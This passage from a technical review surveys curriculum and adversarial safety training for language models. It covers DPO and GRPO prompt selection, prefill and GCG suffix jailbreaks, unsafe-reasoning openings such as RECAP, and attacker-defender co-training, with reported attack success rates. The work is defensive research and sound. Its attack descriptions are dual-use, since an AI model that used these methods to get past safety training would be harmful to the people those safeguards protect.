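Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than standard training on both datasets. Mixed batches solved the forgetting problem, and the CIFAR-10 classifier then resisted every attack of up to seven steps on 73% of images, but it resisted the full range of attacks on only 1%. Testing it only at the strengths used in training would have made it look much safer than it was.

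The curriculum helped once rounding was added, but rounding may make a classifier look more robust than it is. Rounding makes the output change in jumps, so an attack that follows gradients can fail even when a successful alteration exists. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence, and they included other kinds of attack in their tests. The curriculum did much worse when Wang and colleagues (2019) later tested it on a different network, barely beating standard training under a 20-step attack.

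### Stopping an attack once it works

A curriculum with fixed stages needs a rule for when to move to the next one. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead stop attacking each image as soon as the classifier mislabels it, or up to three steps later. Early in training, one or two steps may be enough to cause a mistake. As the classifier becomes more robust, this takes more steps, so the attacks get stronger without a schedule.

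They also explain why the strongest attack can be a bad training example. An attack that continues after succeeding pushes the altered image far into another class's region. In the network's internal representation, altered pictures of cats might then lie among ordinary pictures of dogs, and the classifier has to separate two overlapping groups. If the attack stops early, the altered image stays near the boundary between the classes, and the classifier can correct the error with a small adjustment.

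Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three others on CIFAR-10, using Wang and colleagues' published figures for those three. "Dynamic" training is another curriculum, which sets attack strength by how close the attack has come to an optimum.

| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
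| Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Early stopping | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Early stopping, with twice the pixel limit | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

With the usual limit on pixel changes, early stopping gave the same robustness as standard training and two points more accuracy on unaltered images. When the limit was doubled during training, early stopping lost that accuracy advantage but gained about four points of robustness under PGD. Standard training became much less robust at the doubled limit.

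For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be to train on the mildest version of an attack that still gets a harmful answer. Accuracy on unaltered images corresponds roughly to answering harmless requests, so the image results suggest that training on milder attacks could reduce over-refusal at the same level of safety. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues, who found more over-refusal when they trained on the harder half of their prompts, although that training also reduced ASR.

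### Hard images, and the case for giving them more weight

Difficulty depends on the image as well as the strength of the attack, since some images remain hard to classify under any attack. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their loss under attack, averaged over training. They then trained separate classifiers on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 hardest and 10,000 random images.

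Under PGD training, the classifier trained on easy images kept its test performance to the end. The one trained on random images got worse late in training, a known problem with adversarial training, and the one trained on hard images failed. Training on the hardest images still gave reasonable test accuracy when the images were unaltered or altered only by a weak one-step attack, so the damage came from combining hard images with a strong attack such as PGD.

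Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on the full dataset. The classifier learned the easy images first, and its robustness on test images declined later, while it was fitting the hard ones. They argue that a classifier can fit hard images under attack only by making its output change very steeply between neighbouring inputs, which leaves it vulnerable elsewhere. An estimated upper bound on this steepness was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest.

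Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so bad data may explain part of the effect. Hard images could still help as long as training stopped early. Under that condition, larger training sets gave better classifiers when Liu and colleagues added images in order of difficulty. They also weighted each image by the probability that the classifier assigned to its correct label under attack, which reduces the influence of hard images. This raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 46.2% in a faster form of adversarial training.

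*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends the opposite. It argues that even a very large network lacks the capacity to fit every image equally well under adversarial training, so training should focus on the images where the network is most vulnerable, which are those close to the boundary between classes. The method counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify an image and gives more weight to images that take few. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that all images have equal weight at first because an untrained network's boundaries are too poor for the count to mean much.

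The method improved robustness in its original tests. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which attacks designed with the method in mind defeated it, and they treat this as evidence against emphasising hard images. But the failure may be partly due to how the method measures vulnerability. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an image that the step count rated as robust, although another version of the attack broke it on the fifteenth step. The method therefore gave that image too little weight. On this view, emphasising vulnerable images is sound, but the method emphasised some of the wrong ones.

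Selecting prompts by harmful rate has the same weakness when the rate comes from only a few rollouts. However, the image experiments can't show which language prompts to prefer. A classifier gives an image the same label every time, so its hard images are those with high loss rather than those with a high failure rate over repeated tries.

### A curriculum for safety training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested curricula on language models trained with DPO. Each training example consisted of a prompt, a safe response and a harmful one. The researchers started with 92,840 response pairs from two public datasets, but most pairs had an unsafe preferred response or a safe rejected one. They filtered the pairs using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as judge, which left 10,931, and trained each model on about 7,400 of these.

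To measure difficulty, they sampled one response to each prompt from the untrained target model. A small encoder turned this response and the two supplied ones into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The difficulty score, or margin, is

m = (similarity to the safe response) − (similarity to the harmful response),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If the model's response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the harmful one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. A negative margin means that the model's response is closer to the harmful one, so the pair counts as hard.

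The margin comes from a single rollout, so it doesn't measure how often the model answers harmfully. A prompt that gets harmful answers half the time may look easy or hard depending on which answer was sampled. Embeddings also reflect topic and wording, so if the supplied safe response is a short refusal, a harmless answer that discusses the subject at length may resemble the harmful response more than the safe one.

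Their method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by margin and divides them into three equal groups. Training starts with the easiest group and finishes with the hardest. Within each stage, only the easiest pairs are eligible at first, and the eligible share grows according to a square-root schedule that Platanios and colleagues had proposed for machine translation:

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²).

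Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the stage, and c₀ is 0.01. A stage has about 2,460 pairs, so five passes in batches of 32 take about 384 steps. At step 96, a quarter of the way through, c is √(0.9999 × 0.25 + 0.0001), or 0.50, and training draws from the easier half of the group, about 1,230 pairs. The eligible share reaches 71% at the midpoint and 87% at three quarters, so the schedule adds harder pairs more slowly as the stage goes on.

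After each of the first two stages, the newly trained model replaces the reference model, which DPO uses to measure progress and normally keeps fixed. This update comes from Curri-DPO, a method Pattnaik and colleagues developed to make models more helpful. Curri-DPO ranked four responses to each prompt and trained first on pairs of very different quality, then on closer ones. The ranking orders pairs only within a prompt, whereas the margin puts all pairs on a single scale.

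Kumar and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with three random seeds each. They used versions whose built-in safeguards other developers had removed, so that any safety had to come from the new training. Before training, these models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the prompts in three benchmarks of harmful requests. Standard DPO reduced the average to 23.5%, and Staged-Competence reduced it to 9.9%.

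The improvement was also large under attack. The average success rate across five attacks was 37.4% after standard DPO and 20.9% after Staged-Competence. One attack supplies the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, and its success rate on Qwen dropped from 60.0% to 23.5%. This may be because the training made harmful text less probable throughout an answer, not only in the opening words, where a refusal normally starts. Between the 20th and 100th tokens (words or parts of words), the log probability of harmful text fell by an average of 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence.

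Kumar and colleagues ran three of the five attacks on only 40 harmful requests. On Llama, one of these three showed almost no difference between the training methods. For another attack, they made only one search per request, so a more persistent attacker would succeed more often.

The side effects were small on the measures reported. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were one to three points lower than with standard DPO. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, stayed below 2%. But XSTest doesn't contain the elaborate attack-like framing of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which caused most of the over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. The rate may also be low partly because the starting models' habit of refusing had been removed.

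The judge probably missed many harmful answers. Two of the researchers labelled 200 responses and found that 13 of the 100 that the judge had marked safe were harmful. If 13% of the answers marked safe were harmful for every model, the true averages would be about 33% for standard DPO and 21% for Staged-Competence, and the gap between them would shrink from 13.6 points to 11.7. Kumar and colleagues argue that the judge's errors make the measured gap too small, which would be true if the judge missed the same fraction of each model's harmful answers. We can't tell from the sample which assumption is right, and a third of it came from models without any safety training.

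### How much did the order matter?

Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler versions with the same number of training steps. "Sequential" uses only the easy-to-hard order. "Sqrt-Competence" uses the growing pool without stages. Their version of Curri-DPO uses three stages of increasing difficulty and updates the reference model, but shuffles the pairs within each stage. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on the three benchmarks.

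| Training | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Order alone lowered the average by about four points, out of a total improvement of almost fourteen. The growing pool lowered it more, by between nine and ten points, whether or not training also had stages. Stages with a renewed reference model lowered it by about another four, with or without the growing pool. The two components therefore seem to work independently.

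Most of the growing pool's advantage came from Qwen; on Llama, Sqrt-Competence did slightly worse than simple ordering. Qwen's results also varied most between seeds. On one benchmark, its standard DPO score was 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over the three runs. The improvement from the full method is too large for that variation to explain, but the ranking of the smaller components on any one model is less certain.

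With a growing pool, the model sees easy pairs more often as well as earlier, because they are eligible from the beginning and hard ones only near the end. Let d be a pair's place within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If training draws at random from the eligible pairs, it will use a pair about 10 × (1 − d) times over five passes, which is ten times for the easiest pair, five for the middle one, and almost never for the hardest.

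Sqrt-Competence, the version without stages, shows each pair in the hardest tenth of the dataset 0.5 times on average, while standard DPO shows every pair five times. It therefore comes close to leaving out the hardest examples. Staged-Competence shows those pairs about 1.5 times each, because the hardest group has its own stage. Some of the gain credited to the curriculum could come from training less on hard pairs, regardless of order. Kumar and colleagues could have tested this by shuffling the pairs while showing each one the same number of times as in the curriculum.

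Renewing the reference model also has the side effect of restoring weight to pairs the model has already learned, which DPO would otherwise weight less. With the strength setting used here (0.1), a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once the log probability of the safe response has risen by 30 more than that of the harmful one. A new reference resets the weight to 0.5 and lets the model move further from where it started. The gap in log probability between safe and harmful responses did jump at the start of each new stage, and it ended about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO.

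None of the five versions used three stages of randomly chosen pairs with the same renewals, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes simply from stronger training. They therefore support the complete recipe better than they support the principle of starting with easy examples.

### Rare harms and models that already refuse

Safety training has to work on harms that its examples barely cover. Kumar and colleagues sorted their training and test prompts into harm categories and looked separately at the categories that each had less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these categories made up 14% of the training data but 39% of the test prompts.

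| Harm categories | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of training prompts each | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| 5% or more each | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks (2.1% of training) | 24.2% | 3.8% |

The rate of harmful answers fell by roughly three quarters in both rare and common categories, though the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large in the rare ones. The curriculum therefore seems to have carried over well to harms with few examples, but models still answered harmfully about 1.7 times as often in the rare categories as in the common ones.

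The effect of a curriculum on a model that has already had safety training is more relevant to most developers. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original versions of the three models, with their safeguards intact. After standard DPO, these models gave harmful answers to an average of 2.1% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 1.3% after Staged-Competence. The largest change was on Llama, from 6.7% to 3.8% on one benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, and rates this low left little room for improvement. The five attacks would have been a harder test, but the published results for these models cover only the benchmarks.

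The method's advantage also depended on the size of the model and the data. With Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it reduced harmful responses by 1.6, 13 and 29 points more than standard DPO did. On a separate dataset about four times as large, it brought Qwen's average down from 58.5% to 23.2% but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. These results also came from single runs.

Staged-Competence with three quarters of the original pairs beat standard DPO with all of them. With half the pairs, it still did better on Llama but did worse on Qwen, where the trained model gave harmful answers to 53% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with 39% after standard DPO.

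### Leaving out the hardest pairs

If the growing pool works mainly because the model trains less on hard pairs, dropping those pairs should also help. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that dropping them did help when they used DPO to make models more helpful. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the results. A high loss on a pair means that training on other pairs has not taught the model to prefer the better response in that pair.

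They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. The models did best when trained on the easier pairs alone. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance rose and then fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Up to that point, sorting the pairs gave about the same results as shuffling them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

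The final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of the larger dataset. The table shows how often the models' answers beat those of a GPT-4 model. The length-controlled score corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Model and test | Standard DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
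| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 questions, so the scores on that test may be inflated. The improvement was still substantial on Arena-Hard, which is a fairer check.

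They also tested simpler explanations for the decline. Wrong labels could make pairs look hard, but swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% did not prevent it. Mixing random pairs into each batch to keep the model from forgetting the easy ones didn't help, and neither did changing the learning rate. They attribute the decline to hard pairs exceeding the model's capacity. In a test on one family of models, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with 81%. A 7B model also did better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3B model, which is a reason for caution about using difficulty estimates from smaller models.

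This evidence is about helpfulness, and the paper doesn't measure safety. Dropping hard pairs is riskier in safety training. A pair can have a high loss because nothing else in the dataset resembles it, which would be true of the only few examples of a rare harm. Without those examples, the model may never learn to refuse that harm, which could be much worse than giving a slightly less helpful answer.

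Kumar and colleagues' results are also a reason not to drop hard pairs completely. Staged-Competence trained more on the hardest tenth than Sqrt-Competence did, and it produced safer models. The renewed reference model may explain the difference, so the hard pairs may not have helped. But the results do show that a model can train on a moderate number of hard pairs at the end without losing its earlier gains.

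### Ordering prompts by harmful rate

Neither of these DPO experiments ordered prompts by p. Gupta and colleagues did, but they started with the hardest prompts. Yuvion VL's staged training changed the scoring rules along with the prompts.

A curriculum may help GRPO more than DPO. GRPO needs groups that contain both safe and harmful responses, and training on easier prompts may make these mixed groups more common on harder prompts. Suppose this training lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer to a similar, harder prompt from 4.6 to 2.6. That prompt's harmful rate only falls from 0.99 to 0.93, but the chance of a mixed group in eight rollouts rises from 8% to about 44%, so a prompt that was almost useless at the start becomes a reasonable training example. DPO with supplied responses doesn't need this help, because every pair already contains a safe response.

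The easiest prompts are a poor starting point, though, because they rarely produce mixed groups either. A curriculum for GRPO would need to start with intermediate prompts and add harder ones as their harmful rates fall. If the developer remeasures p regularly, a middle-band rule does this automatically, much as early stopping sets the strength of attacks on an image classifier.

### Training on shorter attacks

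Weak attacks would be useful even without a curriculum if training on them also protected a model against strong ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* for attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request. A search procedure called GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes a harmful answer more likely. Longer strings tend to work better, but finding them takes more memory and time, which makes them harder to use in training.

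Fu and colleagues trained models to give a safe answer despite the added string, and included ordinary instructions to preserve the models' usefulness. The length of the string stayed fixed throughout each training run. They then attacked the models with strings of other lengths. Across five open-weight models, ASR tended to rise with the ratio

√(length in the attack) / (length in training).

The ratio is the square root of the attack length divided by the training length, so if an attacker uses strings four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep it the same. With a training length of 20 tokens, the ratio is 0.22 for attacks of 20 tokens and 0.55 for attacks of 120. Training at this length reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with attacks of up to 120 tokens.

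The square root comes from a proof about a much simpler system, a transformer with a single linear layer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. An attacker can add altered examples, each within a set limit. The proof gives an upper bound on the trained system's error that grows with the ratio. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the necessary training length grows but doesn't give a number of tokens. For example, it doesn't show that 11 tokens are enough against 120, even though 11 is about the square root of 120.

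This result doesn't necessarily contradict the image experiments, in which classifiers trained on weak attacks collapsed under stronger ones, because the two studies strengthened attacks in different ways. Cai and colleagues increased the number of search steps, while Fu and colleagues increased the number of tokens the attacker controls. A model could withstand longer strings found by the same search and still fail against a more thorough search at the original length.

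For fluent attacks like those in WildJailbreak, the nearest equivalent to length would be the number of tactics combined in one prompt, since their strength doesn't depend on length in any simple way. A developer could train on prompts with two or three tactics and test on those with six or seven. If the training protected the model against the stronger prompts, the milder ones would be worth keeping even where they rarely elicit harmful responses.

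## What can be done with prompts that always or never break the model?

A filter that keeps only prompts with mixed results discards prompts that always break the model and prompts that never do. Neither kind provides a training signal for GRPO, and SFT on the model's own responses can't use prompts that never get a safe response. But prompts that always break the model expose some of its most complete failures, and developers can still train on them if they get safe answers from a source other than the model's rollouts. Prompts that never break the model may start to after later training, so they are most useful as tests, though developers can also make them harder and train on them.

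### Checking the two ends

Gupta and colleagues found only five prompts in 5,000 that produced 64 harmful verdicts out of 64 on the 8B model, but more may always work. If the judges miss 5% of harmful answers at random, a prompt that always produces a harmful answer has only about a 4% chance of getting 64 harmful verdicts. Most such prompts would then enter the eligible pool with a measured p just below 1, and their SFT response would be a harmful answer that the judges missed. A developer should therefore read some responses to every prompt with a measured p above about 0.9. This also catches harmless requests that the judges treat as harmful, which belong with the benign prompts.

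Training for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals, as happened when Gupta and colleagues' Control arm trained on harmless prompts. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar decline in models trained to use a search engine, whose searches became steadily less safe as their accuracy on ordinary questions improved. Penalizing internal activations associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety, even with only harmless training data.

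### Safe answers from another model

For prompts that always break the model, Gupta and colleagues propose a method they didn't test. A stronger, safer model would write a response, the target model would rewrite it in its own words, and the same judges would check the result. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) mentions a related dataset, UnsafeChain, which pairs prompts that first drew unsafe outputs with corrected responses.

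Some evidence on where the safe answers should come from appears in Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They compared three kinds of training on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from one dataset, SafeChain:

- The model learned from responses written by a 70-billion-parameter model.
- The model learned from its own responses, written under an instruction to refuse harmful requests and filtered by a safety classifier. This method comes from *ThinkSafe* (2026).
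- In their own method, OPSA, a frozen copy of the model saw such an instruction while the model being trained answered without it. Training moved the model's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's.

| Training | Harmful answers | Benign prompts refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Larger model's responses | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Own responses under an instruction | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
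| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

The figures are averages over the five models. Safety was better with the model's own responses, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. The instruction explicitly asked for refusals, and the larger model's responses probably engaged with the requests more often, which would also explain the lower rate of over-refusal.

OPSA suits prompts that always break the model because it doesn't need a safe rollout. Even when the model's answer is harmful, the copy's probabilities provide a correction at each token. But the copy needs an instruction that makes it behave safely. To choose one, Fu, Yu and colleagues measured the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts on which an instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. On every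 model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. If no instruction makes the copy answer a prompt safely, the developer needs another source of corrections.

The wording of the instruction can also cause problems. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a copy given a written set of safety principles shifted to short, cautious answers, which training could then pass on. *EOPSA* (2026) uses separate hidden hints to tell the copy to refuse harmful requests and to answer benign ones without disclaimers.

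A separate, safer model can replace the copy. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), this worked better when the safer model corrected the target model's own answers than when the target model imitated the safer model's text. Imitation could even leave the target model less robust than ordinary safety training did. That comparison used one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, but it is still a reason to test Gupta and colleagues' proposal before relying on it, because a rewritten response is also fixed text for the target model to imitate.

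### The model's own answer to the plain request

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took the safe response to an adversarial prompt from the model's own refusal of the same request in plain words. Their main method samples that refusal and uses SFT to train the model to give the same answer to the adversarial prompt. A second method trains the model's internal activations on the two prompts to match over the text they share.

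The researchers wrapped each harmful instruction from HarmBench, a public test set, in several kinds of attack. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the adversarial one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They also trained models with DPO, preferring the response to the plain request over the response to the attack, and with SFT on responses from an older model.

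The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The first two columns show ASR, and the last two show the share of benign prompts the model answered.

| Training | ClearHarm with attacks | WildGuardTest | XSTest | WildJailbreak, framed benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
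| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training the model to match answers removed most of the attacks' effect, but the model also refused many more benign prompts. Irpan and colleagues left benign examples out of the training to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would reduce the refusals. The two benign test sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

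The evidence for training a model on its own responses rather than the older model's is mixed. Gemini was less safe but refused less when trained on the older model's responses than when trained on its own. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, was safer but refused more. The attack success rate on ClearHarm was 3.9% with the older model's responses and 33.7% with Gemma's own, and Gemma answered 81.9% and 92.4% of framed benign prompts, respectively.

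Consistency training needs a safe answer to the plain request but not to the adversarial prompt, so it can use prompts with p = 1. If the model answers both versions harmfully, the method trains it to keep doing so. Pools like WildJailbreak suit this approach because their adversarial prompts started as plain requests. But Irpan and colleagues didn't measure harmful rates, so their results don't show how well the method works on prompts that succeed every time.

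Training could also make harmful answers less likely without supplying a safe one. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's uncertainty at each token to give rollouts a nonzero advantage even when all the rewards are equal. But Irpan and colleagues tried negative preference optimization, which trains only against unwanted responses, and couldn't get it to work well despite much tuning.

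### Hints for unsolved problems

Mathematics training has the same difficulty with problems the model never solves. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct rollout correlated strongly and negatively with performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86), though a weaker model would leave more problems unsolved anyway.

One remedy is to give the model part of the solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had almost no chance of solving, added the opening of a human-written solution to each prompt, and instructed the model to build on it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a mix of these prompts and the original problems. Without hints, the trained model solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than a model trained with standard reinforcement learning.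 On competition benchmarks, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

Qu and colleagues found that mixing in easier problems didn't help, because the model improved on those and stalled on the hard ones. Curricula that rely on easy prompts to make hard ones learnable may fail in the same way, although they tested only mathematics. Hint length can also control difficulty. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution the model receives until its success rate is close to a chosen target.

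For an adversarial prompt that always works, the equivalent hint would be the opening of a safe response. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model handled 14% of harmful requests safely, and 51% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a safer model's reasoning. With such openings, many groups of rollouts that would otherwise be uniformly harmful should include both safe and harmful responses.

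In Peng and colleagues' experiments, however, training on safe openings produced a less safe model than the same reinforcement learning without openings. They suggest that the model earned its reward by following the supplied reasoning and never learned to correct itself. Their method also updates the model only on the text after the opening. Fu, Yu and colleagues found that an instruction to refuse changes a model's next-token probabilities most within the first ten tokens of its answer. A safe opening therefore probably supplies the part that the model needs to learn.

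This result doesn't rule out that safe openings could help with prompts at p = 1, where ordinary reinforcement learning has no safe answers to reinforce. Peng and colleagues used prompts of mixed difficulty, and they didn't combine safe openings with unaided attempts at the same prompts, as POPE does with its hints. Until someone tests that combination, SFT on a complete safe answer is the better-supported option, since it trains the opening too.

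### Making safe prompts harder

RECAP, a successful method from Peng and colleagues, starts the model's reasoning with an unsafe opening. The model earns its reward only if it abandons that reasoning and reaches a safe answer. This suits prompts that rarely or never break the model, because the opening makes harmful answers more frequent. For benign prompts, the supplied reasoning argues for refusal, and the model has to overcome it and help.

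The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 benign prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the prompts in the first two groups came with openings, which were 500 words long by default. The comparison method was DAPO on the same prompts without openings. The results are for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
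|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT with an unsafe opening, safe answers | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, helpfulness score | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The improvement on WildJailbreak is the most useful result here, because that test supplied no openings. RECAP also avoided the over-refusal that DAPO caused on this model. However, safety was lower when every harmful prompt had an opening than when an intermediate share did, probably because the model got no practice at starting a safe answer itself.

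RECAP doesn't choose openings by harmful rate, but a related method for mathematics chooses them by success rate. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used 2,147 problems that a small model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, it cut off one wrong attempt at nine different points and kept the opening from which the model reached the correct answer about half the time.

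Training on these versions raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong openings gave 40.7%, and an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems gave 44.0%. The exact length of the openings hardly mattered, since cutting every wrong attempt in half gave 44.3%. After 600 steps, Kim and colleagues collected new wrong attempts from the improved model, and further training on those raised accuracy to 45.0%.

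Their method left out 2,455 problems that the model solved every time, because the model had made no wrong attempts to truncate. RECAP avoids this by taking openings from another model. A safety developer could combine the two approaches by borrowing an unsafe opening and adjusting its length until the target model recovers in about half of its rollouts.

Developers can also rewrite the prompt. A language model can reword the request or combine more attack tactics, and the developer samples the target model's responses to each new version until one breaks it only some of the time. Someone then has to check that the new version still asks for the same harmful thing, or the target model may be trained to refuse a harmless request.

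### Keeping prompts as tests

Prompts that never work can also serve as regression tests, which developers rerun after each round of training to check whether the model has become less safe. These tests take little compute, since one rollout for each of the 2,607 prompts that never worked on Gupta and colleagues' 8B model is less than 1% of the 320,000 rollouts in the original measurement. If later training made the model answer these prompts harmfully 1% of the time on average, one rollout per prompt would produce about 26 harmful answers.

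A few failures don't necessarily mean the model has become less safe. The developer chose these prompts because they had shown no failures, so even the earlier version would probably fail on some in fresh rollouts. The right comparison is therefore with those fresh rollouts. Any prompt that fails needs a longer measurement before it moves into training, because one harmful verdict could be a rare event or a judge's mistake.

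### An illustration with 1,000 prompts

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has measured the model's success rate on 1,000 adversarial prompts and plans to use SFT first, then GRPO with eight rollouts per group. The limits are success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, where 57% of groups contain both successes and failures.

| Measured p | Prompts | Use in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 for SFT, 5 for the final test, 5 moved to the benign set |
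| 0.9 to below 1 | 30 | 24 for SFT, 6 for the final test |
| 0.1 to below 0.9 | 200 | 160 for GRPO, 40 for the final test |
| Above 0 to below 0.1 | 240 | Held back until the next measurement |
| 0 | 500 | 400 for regression tests, 100 for rewriting |

The five prompts moved to the benign set proved harmless when read. For the 20 SFT prompts with p = 1, the developer uses the model's refusal of the plain request if there is one, and a safer model's response otherwise. For the 24 prompts just below 1, the developer can use the model's own safe rollouts once a person has checked them. Both training stages also include benign prompts with adversarial framing.

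After SFT, the developer measures the 204 training prompts again. Of the 44 used for SFT, 25 now fall between 0.1 and 0.9 and join the GRPO set, 12 have dropped below 0.1, and 7 still nearly always work and need a different safe answer. Of the 160 intended for GRPO, 50 have also dropped below 0.1 because of SFT. GRPO therefore trains on 135 prompts, and the 62 that have become too easy join the 240 held back.

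After GRPO, the model still gives a harmful answer to 8 of the 400 regression prompts. The developer samples 64 new rollouts for each of the 8, and the 3 prompts with a harmful rate above 0.1 enter the next round of training. Meanwhile, rewriting has produced usable versions of 40 of the 100 prompts set aside for it. The developer also checks which benign prompts the model has started to refuse and adds those to the next round. The 51 prompts in the final test are never used for training.

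## What happens when attacker and defender train together?

A fixed pool of adversarial prompts stops producing failures as the target model improves, but an attacker model that trains alongside the target can keep finding prompts that work. OpenAI found that training the two together made target models more robust than training against a fixed attacker. However, the attacker is usually rewarded for succeeding, so it learns to write prompts that always work rather than those with intermediate success rates, from which GRPO learns fastest. It may also keep repeating one type of attack.

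Researchers in this area call the target model the defender.

### Why a fixed pool runs dry

Successful training leaves fewer prompts that still elicit harmful responses, because it lowers the harmful rates of the prompts it trains on and of similar ones. In Gupta and colleagues' WildJailbreak sample, 1,150 of the 5,000 prompts had a harmful rate of at least 10% on the 8B model. If training lowered every prompt's log-odds by 3, only the about 190 prompts that had started at 69% or more would still reach 10%.

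Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *SEAS*. They trained an attacker and a defender for three rounds, both starting from versions of Llama-3-8B without safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the defender answered each one five times. DPO then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked over those that hadn't, and the defender to prefer its safe answers over its harmful ones. The table shows how often each version of the attacker succeeded against each version of the defender.

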